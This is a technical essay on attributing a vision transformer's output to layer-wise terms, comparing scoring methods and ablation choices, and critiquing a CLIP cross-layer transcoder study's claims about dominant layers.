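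**Variance across images** gives the constant term a score of zero. The variances of b and c are 4 and 1, but the variance of the sum is only 1 because b and c partly cancel. The terms' covariances with the sum still add up to exactly this variance. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) proves that each term's covariance with the sum is its Shapley value, which is the average amount by which adding the term raises the variance, over all orders of adding the terms. Adding b first raises the variance from 0 to 4, while adding it after c leaves the variance at 1. The average increase is 2, which is also the covariance of b with the sum.

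For vectors, one adds up the covariances over all coordinates. The result is closely related to the projection score, except that one first subtracts from every term its average over the dataset, then divides the average inner product by the average squared length. This would show which layers account for the differences between images. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report this score.

**Direct logit attribution** projects each term onto the direction the output layer uses for a class. A logit is a class score before the softmax. In CLIP, this direction is the class's text embedding, and the term first goes through the frozen normalisation and the matrix P. Unlike the projection score, this method requires choosing classes, often two to compare. A constant term can still score high if it favours one class in every image.

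*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) applied this method to BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens. The study used 10,000 generated images of dart shapes with the notch hidden, so that the model could either restore the notch or complete a triangle. Each component's score was its projection onto the tokens for a filled notch minus its projection onto those for an empty one. The running sum of these scores stayed close to neutral until the last layer, where it shifted towards the triangle. Attention heads in the later layers pushed in opposite directions.

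One head in the first layer consistently pushed the output towards the triangle, but its direct contribution was too small to decide the outcome. Even so, scaling its output to 30% moved the model's completions towards the notch. Most of this head's influence probably passed through later layers. Direct logit attribution misses such influence because it covers only direct effects, as do all the scores in the table when applied to the terms of the final representation.

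Balasubramanian and colleagues compute a **feature-specific score** for a kind of visual content, such as pattern or location, instead of a single class. For "pattern", they encode phrases such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" with CLIP's text encoder and turn the results into a set of perpendicular directions. For models other than CLIP, they first map each component's output into CLIP's space with a trained linear map. They then project the component's output and the whole representation onto each direction for many images. The score is the correlation between the two projections across images, averaged over the directions.

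Correlation ignores scale. If we divided b by a thousand and added the remainder to other terms so that the sum stayed the same, b would still score 1. The score therefore measures how well a component tracks a feature, not how much of the representation the component supplies. For a constant term such as a, the correlation is undefined.

To check the score, Balasubramanian and colleagues also ranked components by how closely each one's similarity to a text follows CLIP's own. The average rank correlations between the two rankings were between 0.68 and 0.85 for five models. But both rankings use correlations with nearly the same representation, so they would agree somewhat in any case. Better evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers took ten components that scored high for location but not for birds and replaced each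 with its average over the dataset. This raised CLIP's accuracy on its worst group of images from 50.7% to 74.4%.

### The CLIP heatmaps

Chatzoudis and colleagues present their projection scores as heatmaps, with a column for each target layer and a row for each source layer. They average the scores over images, separately for class tokens and patch tokens. Their main example is ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100.

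For patch tokens, each layer's features account for most of that layer's predicted MLP output, and neighbouring layers receive modest credit. The first layer also keeps a noticeable share at every depth, which the researchers suggest may be because edges and textures persist in later representations. For the class token, credit is spread over many source layers, and several early layers score about as high as the last layer, or higher, for the last layer's own output.

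The supplement gives heatmaps for both encoders, all three datasets and all three sparsity rules. In all of them, the class token's credit is spread more widely than the patch tokens', although the accompanying text also describes contributions from nearby layers as the strongest.

Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final class-token representation combines signals from many layers and does not come mainly from the last MLP block. The residual sum alone makes that likely, since the last MLP output is one of its 25 terms. The heatmaps show only that the CLT predicts the last MLP output from features at many depths.

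The early layers may also score high because they contribute to the constant part of the output. The class token starts as the same vector for every image, and only one attention block has added to it when the first encoder reads it. Features that are active for nearly every image should be easy to find at that point, and the decoders could use them to supply a constant to all later layers. Subtracting each term's dataset average before scoring would show how much of the early layers' credit remains without this constant.

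A few tokens can distort a layer's average score. The score divides by the squared length of ŷ, so a token with a very short ŷ can give layers very large positive or negative scores. If a layer scores 0.5 on 99 images and 10 on one image where the terms nearly cancel, its average is 0.595. Averaging the inner products and squared lengths before dividing would reduce this effect, and the scores would still add up to 1.

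It is also unknown how much the heatmaps would change if the CLTs were retrained from a different random start. Results from translation models give some reason for caution. Mickus and Vázquez trained three models on the same Russian-English data and correlated changes in a term's cosine with changes in translation quality during training. For the bias term, the strength of the correlation was 0.41 in one run and below 0.10 in another. Such scores also correlated better with average quality over the test set than with the quality of individual sentences, so a pattern that holds on average may not hold for single inputs.

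### Average credit and concentration within an image

The heatmaps show credit for the class token spread broadly across layers, while the paper's abstract describes the final representation as concentrated in a few dominant terms. Both can be true, because averaging over images can hide concentration within each image. For example, if twelve images each have a score of 1 for a different layer and 0 for the rest, every layer's average score is 1/12. The average heatmap would look the same if every layer scored 1/12 in every image.

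Concentration therefore has to be measured within each image before averaging. The simplest measure is the top-k share, which is the sum of the k highest scores. If all twelve scores were equal, the top four would account for a third of the credit, so one third is the baseline for "keep the top four". Negative scores can push the share above 100%. In the three-vector example, the top two scores add up to 18/17, or 106%, and the third is −1/17, which brings the total back to 100%.

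Entropy uses all the scores, but it needs shares that are positive and add up to 1. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) obtains them by dividing each score's absolute value by the total of the absolute values:

$$p_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_j |s_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

H is 0 when one term has all the credit and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of terms, when the shares are equal. In the example, the shares are 12/19, 6/19 and 1/19, so H is 0.81. Raising e to this power gives 2.2, which can be read as the effective number of terms. Dividing H by its maximum gives 0.74. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, uses this normalised form to make samples with different numbers of features comparable. It also uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality, on the absolute scores.

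In the twelve-image example, the entropies average 0, or one effective layer per image, while the entropy of the average scores corresponds to twelve effective layers.

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. Scores of 10 and −9 become shares of 53% and 47%, as if two layers had contributed almost equally. Reporting the total of the absolute scores next to the entropy would help. The total is 1 when no score is negative, 19/17 in the three-vector example, and 19 for the scores 10 and −9.

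All these measures describe the scores, and a few layers can have most of the score without having most of the influence on the prediction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, includes a measure based on the model's behaviour. This measure, effective complexity, is the smallest number of important features needed to keep the model's expected loss within a chosen tolerance. In the three-vector example, keeping b alone preserves the prediction "cat", so one term is enough, but b does not have the highest projection score.

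Chatzoudis and colleagues base the claim that a few terms dominate on ablations. They rank the source layers separately for each image, then either remove the highest-scoring layer or keep only the top four. They don't report entropies or top-k shares.

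## How terms are removed and what removal can show

Researchers use ablation to find out whether the terms with the highest scores also matter most to the model's predictions. For layer-wise terms, the test has five steps:

1. Rank the terms of each image by score.
2. Choose a replacement value for removed terms.
3. Replace the highest-ranked terms, or keep those and replace all the others.
4. Run the rest of the model to get new class probabilities.
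5. Compare these with the original probabilities over many images.

Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change, as it did in the transcoder replacements, so the last step also needs KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the original probability of class k and $q_k$ is the new one. It rises with any change, including a gain in confidence in the same class. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, therefore also record the rank of the true class among all classes. Scaling all the class scores up or down changes the model's confidence but not this rank.

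### Four replacement values

The earlier example had the terms a = (3, 0), b = (1, 2) and c = (0, −1). The second image has the same a, but b is (1, −2) and c is (0, 1). These two images are the whole dataset, and the similarities are multiplied by 2 before the softmax. (CLIP's factor is much larger, but here it would push every probability close to 0 or 1.) The first image's sum, (4, 1), has a similarity of 0.24 with "cat", which gives that class a probability of 73%.

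Zero ablation replaces a term with zeros to show what the model would output if the term contributed nothing. Mean ablation replaces the term with its average over the dataset, so it shows how much the output depends on how the term varies between images. Resample ablation replaces the term with its value on another image to show what happens when the term describes the wrong image.

Li and Janson (2024) add a fourth method, optimal ablation, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It replaces a term with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the dataset. This tests how well the model could do if the term carried no information about the image.

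The table shows what happens to the first image when each method replaces b.

| Ablation of b | Replacement | New sum | Similarity with "cat" | Prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 0.24 | cat | 0 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | −0.32 | dog | 0.58 |
| Mean | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | −0.24 | dog | 0.44 |
| Resample, from image 2 | (1, −2) | (4, −3) | −0.60 | dog | 1.24 |
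| Optimal | (very large, 0) | (very large, −1) | about 0 | near tie | 0.11 |

All four methods show that b matters, but the KL divergences differ by a factor of more than ten. Li and Janson explain such gaps by distinguishing deletion from spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information that makes the model treat the input as a different one or as unlike anything in its training data. Resampling b deletes the evidence for "cat" and also inserts evidence for "dog".

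None of the four replacements contains information about the current image, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences where it has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this reasoning, most of the damage from the other three methods came from spoofing rather than lost information.

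Optimal ablation can replace a term with a value that no image ever produces. In the example, removing b leaves c as the only evidence, and c favors the wrong class in both images. The best constant has an enormous first coordinate, which makes the effect of c very small and leaves the two classes nearly tied. Finding the constant also requires gradient descent, which must be repeated for every set of terms.

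The term a is (3, 0) in every image, so neither mean ablation nor resampling changes anything. Zero ablation leaves (1, 1), which raises the second coordinate of the normalised vector from 0.24 to 0.71. The model still predicts "cat", but with a probability of 94% instead of 73%, and the KL divergence is 0.25. Someone who used only zero ablation and KL divergence would conclude that a matters to this prediction, even though it is constant across images.

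Researchers do not agree on the best replacement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for values from other inputs, because both zeros and means can lie far from anything the component outputs. In the example, the mean of b is (1, 0), which occurs in neither image. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues for mean ablation over swaps between matched pairs of inputs, because a swap doesn't change what the two inputs have in common, so the test misses the components that handle it. The same would apply to the edited images that Żukowska and colleagues use. The background outside the erased object is nearly the same in both versions, so the test could miss a component that reads only this background.

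Resampling also makes larger changes than mean ablation. In the example, mean ablation moves b by 2. A random draw from the two images moves it by 0 half the time and by 4 the other half, so the root-mean-square change is 2.83, or √2 times as large. Kousar and Zia give the same factor for real networks. They tested MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. In the smallest model, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of twelve blocks and significantly less in none. The two methods still ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

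### Why zero can be an unfamiliar input

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is not a special activation value for a network. In the example, the first coordinate of the sum is 4 for both images. Removing a changes it to 1, a value that never occurs in normal use. In a real network, later layers are trained with such constants present, so setting one to zero can disrupt those layers even if the constant carried no information.

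Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, demonstrate this with registers, extra learned tokens that, like the class token, correspond to no image patch. They replaced all four registers after every block in two vision transformers trained without labels, then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise ImageNet classes from the class token.

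| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Dataset mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers of other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

DINOv3 works with any plausible values in its registers, although zero ablation alone would suggest that it depends heavily on what they hold about an image. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered scores by at most one point in these models, so whether four zero vectors do harm depends on where they appear.

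The evidence is stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3. In DINOv3, the plausible replacements left the patch vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 to the originals, so they barely tested the model's robustness. In DINOv2, the replacements changed the vectors more, with similarities of about 0.95 to 0.96, and accuracy still held up.

Replacing the class token with its mean after every block, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, just as replacing it with zeros did. Comparing zero and mean ablation therefore takes little compute and shows whether a term matters for its image-specific content or only for its constant part.

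### Editing the sum or the computation

Replacing a term in the finished sum measures its direct effect, and replacing a block's output while the network is running measures its total effect.

Removing source layer 1's term from a cross-layer transcoder's prediction of the last MLP output is a narrower intervention than ablating layer 1, because the layer's terms for the eleven earlier MLP outputs stay in place. Testing the whole source layer would require removing all twelve of its terms and letting the later layers recompute. Heimersheim and Nanda call interventions that reach only one target component path patching. Path patching can distinguish a component that acts through a second one from a component that acts directly while the second one amplifies its effect. Ablating whole components gives the same result in both cases.

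Even an edit to the finished sum involves some recomputation. If we zero-ablate a but still divide by the original length of 4.12, the remaining sum (1, 1) becomes (0.24, 0.24), and its inner product with "cat" is still 0.24. The whole effect of removing a therefore comes from dividing by the new length. Freezing CLIP's last layer normalisation would not prevent this, because cosine similarity divides by the length again.

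### Removing a set and keeping a set

Removing a set of terms tests whether the set is necessary, and keeping only that set tests whether it is sufficient. A set can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose an image has terms p and q, which each add 2 units of evidence for "cat", and a constant term r that favours "dog". The model predicts "cat" if the total is positive. Mean ablation of p or q replaces it with 0 and leaves r in place.

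| Terms in the sum | Total if r = −3 | Total if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | 1, cat | 3, cat |
| q and r (p removed) | −1, dog | 1, cat |
| p and r (q removed) | −1, dog | 1, cat |
| r alone (both removed) | −3, dog | −1, dog |

With r = −3, the prediction requires both p and q. Removing either term flips it, so each seems to account for the whole prediction, and adding the two effects would count it twice. With r = −1, either p or q is enough. Removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so someone who tested only single terms would dismiss both. Since p and q are the same in both cases, no score computed from them alone can distinguish the cases.

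Removing components from an intact model finds AND cases, where every component is needed, but misses OR cases, where any one is enough. Restoring components in a model with corrupted activations finds OR cases but misses AND cases. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends combining the two interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret backup components, which take over when others fail, as OR cases.

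Ablating blocks one at a time can understate their combined effect. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation of one attention block reduced accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, but ablating all six together reduced it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single effects. Kousar and Zia found that this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4 across three model sizes and both block types.

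The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama language model did well with only the attention heads that one method selected, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing another method's selection. The paper suggests that other heads may have been redundant with the selected ones, or that switching off the other heads may have removed interference.

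Even if four late terms in a finished sum are sufficient to preserve the prediction, the model might not work with only those four layers, because the discarded layers helped to compute the terms. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that a component restored at layer N has already processed the original outputs of all earlier layers.

### Controls

Damage from removing the top-ranked term means little without a comparison, because removing any other term might have done as much. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of language models, removing the selected connections reduced median accuracy on one task to 0.52, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. With only twelve terms, it is feasible to test all 12 single removals and all 495 ways of keeping four terms instead of a random sample, because edits to the finished sum require rerunning only the last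 steps of the model.

However, a random term is often shorter than the top-ranked one and may do less damage for that reason alone. Kousar and Zia control for this with a size-matched null. They calculate the change that mean ablation would make to a block's output, shuffle its coordinates, and add the shuffled change instead. The shuffled change has the same length and enters the network at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed.

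They ran this test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer with 12 layers. In five layers, real ablation of the attention output lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled change did, by up to 4.2 points. The shuffled change did more damage in two layers. In the first layer, it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for real ablation, perhaps because shuffling moved large values into coordinates that are normally small. In MambaVision, real and shuffled changes did nearly the same damage, so most of the small drops there came from where the change was made and how large it was. This control is especially relevant to projection scores because they favour long terms.

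With projection scores, the lowest-ranked term may have a strongly negative score, so removing it can have a large effect. In the example, removing c, the lowest of the three terms, raises the probability of "cat" from 73% to 86%. Terms with scores near zero are worth testing as well, because removing them should change little if the scores are right.

One also needs to know what happens when every term is gone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds this into its measure of faithfulness:

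$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is average performance, M is the full model, C is the model with only the kept terms, and ∅ is the model with every term replaced. Suppose accuracy is 62% for the full model, 61% with four terms kept and 60% with none. Keeping the four terms preserves 98% of the full model's accuracy, but only half of the two points that the twelve terms contribute. If removing all twelve changed accuracy by a tenth of a point, the test could provide almost no evidence about which ones matter.

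Supporting a claim that a few terms dominate requires testing several set sizes. If keeping four terms works, one or two might have been enough, and so might any four. A curve over all sizes, next to curves for random orders, would settle this. But Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in cumulative curves when they studied scores for image pixels in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. Cumulative tests remove low-ranked pixels only after the high-ranked ones are gone, so they never compare the two groups directly. Common measures of this kind failed to distinguish some advanced explanation methods from random scores.

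The alternative, SaCo, removes each group separately and compares all pairs. If removing the higher-scored group affects the model's confidence at least as much as removing the other, SaCo adds the difference between their scores to the explanation's total. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. Dividing this total by the sum of all the differences gives a coefficient between −1 and 1.

The same calculation applies to layer terms. In the example, the projection scores are 12/17 for a, 6/17 for b and −1/17 for c. Under mean ablation, only the pair a and b is in the wrong order, and the coefficient is 14/26, or 0.54. Under zero ablation, removing a raises the model's confidence even more than removing c does, so the pair a and c is also in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls to −12/26, or −0.46. The replacement value therefore determines whether the same scores look fairly faithful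 or clearly unfaithful.

A related control is to correlate the contributions an explanation assigns with the measured effects. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, built an image classifier whose class score is an exact sum over parts of the object and pairs of parts. Because an exact sum alone is no evidence of faithfulness, they removed each part from the image, reran the whole model, and compared the effect with the part's assigned contribution. On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation was 0.94 for their model and at most 0.34 for six others.

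Curves based on removal order separated the models less clearly. Removing parts in the claimed order beat removing them in random order by 15.7 points for the new model and 12.0 points for the best competitor. So a method can put the most influential parts near the top and still get most of the ranking wrong.

The high correlation partly results from the design. The new classifier encodes each part without access to the others, so removing a part can affect only its own term and the terms for pairs that include it. When Tomczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with attention across the whole image, which mixes information between parts, the correlation fell to 0.31. The layers of an ordinary vision transformer resemble these mixed parts because each layer works on the output of the earlier ones.

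### How much the choice of ablation matters

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation test: how large the units are, whether to replace a unit's whole output or only what it passes to certain later units, what value to replace it with, which tokens to alter, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to alter the selected units or all the others.

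They varied several of these for a known circuit in GPT-2-small, a set of components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for naming the recipient in a sentence. The score was the ablated model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The original test gave 87%, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging the preferences first and then calculating one percentage.

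Such differences can change which components count as part of the correct answer. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Like the term a, this connection is essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three matched the correct answer perfectly once that answer was defined with resample ablation, which the methods also used.

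Later studies of language models report similar shifts:

- In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), researchers tried to find backup attention heads by ranking heads according to the effect of removing each one. The quality of the ranking, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. A method that removes heads in combination scored at least 0.94 with every replacement value, so this sensitivity is avoidable in some cases.
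- In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values and not from real specialisation.
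- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means as a check.

In *Circuit Condensation*, researchers selected circuits using values from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, one of these circuits kept a score of 0.92 while others fell to 0.00. The researchers suspect that sensitivity to the choice of replacement values grows with the number of connections replaced. If the same holds for layer-wise terms, the result of keeping four of twelve terms depends more on that choice than the result of removing one, because eight terms are replaced at once.

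## What happened when dominant terms were removed from CLIP

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested their claim about dominant terms on ViT-B/32. For each test image, they ranked the twelve source-layer terms in the cross-layer transcoder's prediction of the last MLP output by projection score. They then put one of three vectors in place of the real MLP output and let CLIP classify the image:

- the sum of all twelve terms
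- the sum without the highest-scored term
- the sum of the four highest-scored terms, with zeros for the other eight

They did this once for the class token alone and once for all tokens. The first table gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Dataset | Tokens edited | Original | All twelve terms | Top term removed | Top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All | 61.65% | 61.31% | 59.68% | 59.96% |
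| CIFAR-100 | Class token | 61.65% | 61.31% | 59.91% | 60.72% |
| COCO | All | 43.12% | 43.26% | 42.98% | 43.02% |
| COCO | Class token | 43.12% | 43.26% | 42.78% | 43.00% |
| ImageNet-100 | All | 80.42% | 80.54% | 74.94% | 80.56% |
| ImageNet-100 | Class token | 80.42% | 80.54% | 74.86% | 80.48% |

The second gives the KL divergence from the original model's class probabilities.

| Dataset | Tokens edited | All twelve terms | Top term removed | Top four kept |
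|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All | 0.0104 | 0.0800 | 0.0714 |
| CIFAR-100 | Class token | 0.0104 | 0.0704 | 0.0582 |
| COCO | All | 0.0103 | 0.1619 | 0.0156 |
| COCO | Class token | 0.0103 | 0.1157 | 0.0155 |
| ImageNet-100 | All | 0.0073 | 0.2320 | 0.0109 |
| ImageNet-100 | Class token | 0.0073 | 0.2733 | 0.0106 |

The accuracies with all twelve terms match the supplement's figures for ReLU-Top-k on all three datasets, and neither of the other sparsity rules matches on all three. The test therefore probably covers three of the 18 transcoders (CLTs) that the researchers trained. It doesn't cover ViT-B/16, the encoder used for their main heatmap.

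CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so 0.01 percentage points of accuracy is one image. All the accuracies for COCO and ImageNet-100 are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 5,000 test images each. The image counts below assume this is correct.

### The argument for faithful scores

The best evidence comes from ImageNet-100. With all tokens edited, removing the top term lowers accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, a net loss of 280 correct predictions. Keeping only the top four terms gives 80.56%, one more correct prediction than keeping all twelve. Chatzoudis and colleagues take the first result to show that the top-scored layer is necessary and the second to show that a small set of layers is sufficient. They conclude that the scores are faithful and cite similar trends on the other datasets as support.

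In all six rows, removing the eight lowest-scored terms changes the class probabilities less than removing the top-scored term alone. On ImageNet-100, the two KL divergences differ by a factor of more than 20. A random ranking would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the scores must reflect something that affects the output, possibly just the length of the terms.

"Necessary" seems too strong a description of the first result, though, because the model still classifies 74.94% of the images correctly without its top-scored term. That is 93% of its accuracy with all twelve terms.

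### CIFAR-100 and COCO

The evidence that the top four terms are sufficient is much weaker on CIFAR-100. With all tokens edited, removing the top term lowers accuracy by 1.63 points, and keeping only the top four lowers it by 1.35. The difference is 28 images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The KL divergences are also close, at 0.080 and 0.071. Removing the bottom eight terms together therefore has about the same effect as removing the top one.

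The two conditions differ more clearly in accuracy when only the class token is edited. Removing the top term then lowers accuracy by 1.40 points, while keeping only four terms lowers it by 0.59. But the KL divergence with four terms is 0.058, more than five times its value with all twelve.

The paper's introduction nevertheless presents recovery with the top four layers as a general result. The poster by Chatzoudis and colleagues does too, although it also reports CIFAR-100 losses that contradict this claim, 1.97 points from removing the top term and 1.69 from keeping four. These losses are larger than those above because they are relative to the original model and so include the CLT's reconstruction error. The poster omits the KL divergences.

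On COCO, accuracy hardly changes in any condition. With all tokens edited, removing the top term reduces the number of correct predictions by a net 14 out of 5,000, and keeping only the top four terms reduces it by 12. If more than about 50 images switched between right and wrong, a net loss of 14 would be within two standard deviations of zero. Accuracy alone gives no clear evidence on COCO that the top term, or any other term, matters.

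The KL divergences are 0.162 without the top term and 0.016 with the top four. For scale, if a model with only two classes gives one of them a probability of 80%, a KL divergence of 0.162 corresponds to a fall to about 53%, and one of 0.016 to a fall to about 72%. The predicted class is the same in both cases, but the first change is far more serious.

It's unclear what happened to the COCO predictions. Many may have flipped, with gains and losses cancelling out. Or the model's confidence may have changed while most predictions stayed the same. COCO photographs also tend to show several kinds of object, so probability could have moved between classes that are both present. The flip rate would help distinguish these possibilities, but the supplement by Chatzoudis and colleagues, which reports flip rates for replacing whole MLP outputs, doesn't report them for this test.

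### The other 24 terms stay in place

Call the class token's vector after the last attention block h. In the notation of the residual sum,

$$h = z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{12} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{11} m_l$$

and CLIP classifies the image from

$$P\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h + \sum_{i \in K} c_{i\to12}\Big)$$

where K is the set of source layers whose terms are kept. The vector h contains 24 of the 25 terms in the residual sum, and it is identical in every condition of the test. Only the second part changes.

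"Keeping four terms" therefore means keeping four pieces of $m_{12}$ along with everything else the model computed. If the model stays accurate, h and the four pieces are together enough for that accuracy. This doesn't show that the four pieces make up most of the final representation, or even contribute much to it.

The published figures don't include the accuracy of h alone, with all twelve terms removed, so the share of the twelve terms' gain that four terms preserve is unknown. On CIFAR-100 with all tokens edited, accuracy is 61.31% with twelve terms and 59.96% with four. If h alone reached 50%, the four terms would preserve 88% of the gain. If it reached 59%, they would preserve 42%, and if it reached 60.5%, adding them would lower accuracy.

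There are reasons to expect h to do fairly well by itself. Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP's MLP blocks together have only a small direct effect. *ClearCLIP* (2024), a study of image segmentation, reports that removing the MLP block from CLIP's last layer made little difference. That result is for patch tokens, however, and the class token may behave differently.

Removing one piece of the last MLP output lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 5.6 points, but this doesn't necessarily mean the output as a whole matters, because removing one piece can do more damage than removing all of them. If two terms largely cancel, deleting both changes almost nothing, while deleting one leaves the other unopposed. Gandelsman and colleagues lost only 1% to 3% accuracy when they replaced the direct contributions of every MLP block with their means. Their models and classes were different, so the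 numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the likeliest explanations for the larger drop from a much smaller removal are the use of zeros instead of means and the loss of balance between terms. Neither the paper nor the poster discusses this possibility.

The same caution applies to the eight low-scored terms. Removing them together has almost no effect on ImageNet-100, but some could still be important individually if they are large and cancel one another.

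### Why the two token settings differ

Editing the patch tokens at the last MLP block can't affect the classification, because nothing after that block carries their content to the class token. The supplement confirms this. Replacing only the patch tokens' last MLP outputs with CLT predictions leaves accuracy unchanged at 61.65%, 43.12% and 80.42% on the three datasets. In the tables above, the two settings also give identical results as long as all twelve terms are present.

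Yet they give different results once terms are removed. This can only happen if the class token loses different terms in the two settings, so the rankings must differ.

Chatzoudis and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their formula for the score averages over tokens. When all tokens are included, 49 of the 50 scores in that average come from patch tokens. They probably computed one ranking per image from this average and applied it to every token, including the class token. If they had ranked the terms separately for each token, the class token would have lost the same terms in both settings and the rows would match.

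If this is right, the "all tokens" rows are an accidental control, because they show how removing terms by a ranking made mostly for other tokens affects the class token. A ranking based on the class token's own scores should do better. Removing its top term should do more damage, and keeping its top four should preserve more.

The first prediction fails for KL divergence on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100 and COCO, removing the term selected using the class token's own ranking gives a lower KL divergence than removing the one selected using the other ranking (0.070 against 0.080 and 0.116 against 0.162). The class token's own ranking identifies the more damaging term only on ImageNet-100 (0.273 against 0.232). The second prediction holds for KL divergence on all three datasets, though the difference is clear only on CIFAR-100 (0.058 against 0.071).

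On CIFAR-100 and COCO, the term with the highest score is often not the one whose removal changes the class probabilities most. This is a problem for the claim that the scores are faithful, and it appears in the same results that are meant to support that claim.

In the heatmaps, patch tokens' scores strongly favour each layer's own features, so the other ranking, which averages over mostly patch tokens, would usually put source layer 12 first. The class token's own scores may often put an earlier layer first, in which case they would understate how much the class token depends on source layer 12. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report which layers came first.

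### What the test leaves out

The missing layer names matter because layers are ranked separately for each image, so the dominant layers may differ between images. If source layer 12 came first in nearly every image, the result would be about one layer. If the top position rotated among all twelve, no layer would be dominant in general, and each image would have its own small set of dominant layers. A count of how often each layer came first would show how much the top position varied.

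Because the four terms are chosen separately for each image, the good result with four terms doesn't mean that eight source layers could be deleted from the CLT. Different images may keep different layers, and all twelve may be in use across a whole dataset. Choosing the terms per image also improves the result, since they are by definition the four that best reproduce that image's own sum along its direction.

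The researchers also didn't remove the lowest-scored term, a randomly chosen term, or a random set of eight. Of the 495 possible sets of four terms to keep, 165 include the top term. Perhaps nearly all of those 165 would have preserved accuracy on ImageNet-100, in which case the top term matters but the choice of the other three doesn't. Perhaps the top term alone would have been enough. The test used only one set size, so it can't distinguish these cases.

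Setting terms to zero creates another problem, because CLIP may need a constant term, just as BERT's output layer needed its bias term. Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and the evidence in each image favours the right class by 0.01 in cosine similarity. Suppose also that h favours "dog" by 0.03 in every image, and a constant term in the last MLP output favours "cat" by 0.03. The two offsets cancel, so every prediction is correct. Setting the constant term to zero makes the model answer "dog" every time, and accuracy falls to 50%. Mean ablation would not change any prediction.

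An effect like this could explain part of the 5.6 points on ImageNet-100, since without a bias vector the source-layer terms have to supply the constant part of the output. Ding and colleagues include a decoder bias in their per-layer transcoders for CLIP. A CLT with such a bias could keep at least some of the constant part when terms are set to zero, although training wouldn't necessarily put all of it in the bias.

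The paper appeared in the proceedings of a CVPR 2026 workshop on explainable AI. In June 2026, Chatzoudis and colleagues restated the conclusion about necessary and sufficient layers on their project page, without further controls. As of October 2026, there seems to be no replication or direct reply. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model to criticise the method in general, but doesn't address this experiment.

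### The strongest claim the data support

On ImageNet-100, when a CLT divides the last MLP output of CLIP ViT-B/32 into twelve terms, CLIP's predictions are sensitive to zeroing the term with the highest projection score in each image, but barely change when the eight lowest are zeroed together. On COCO, the same pattern appears in the class probabilities but not detectably in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the predictions are also sensitive to zeroing the eight lowest terms.

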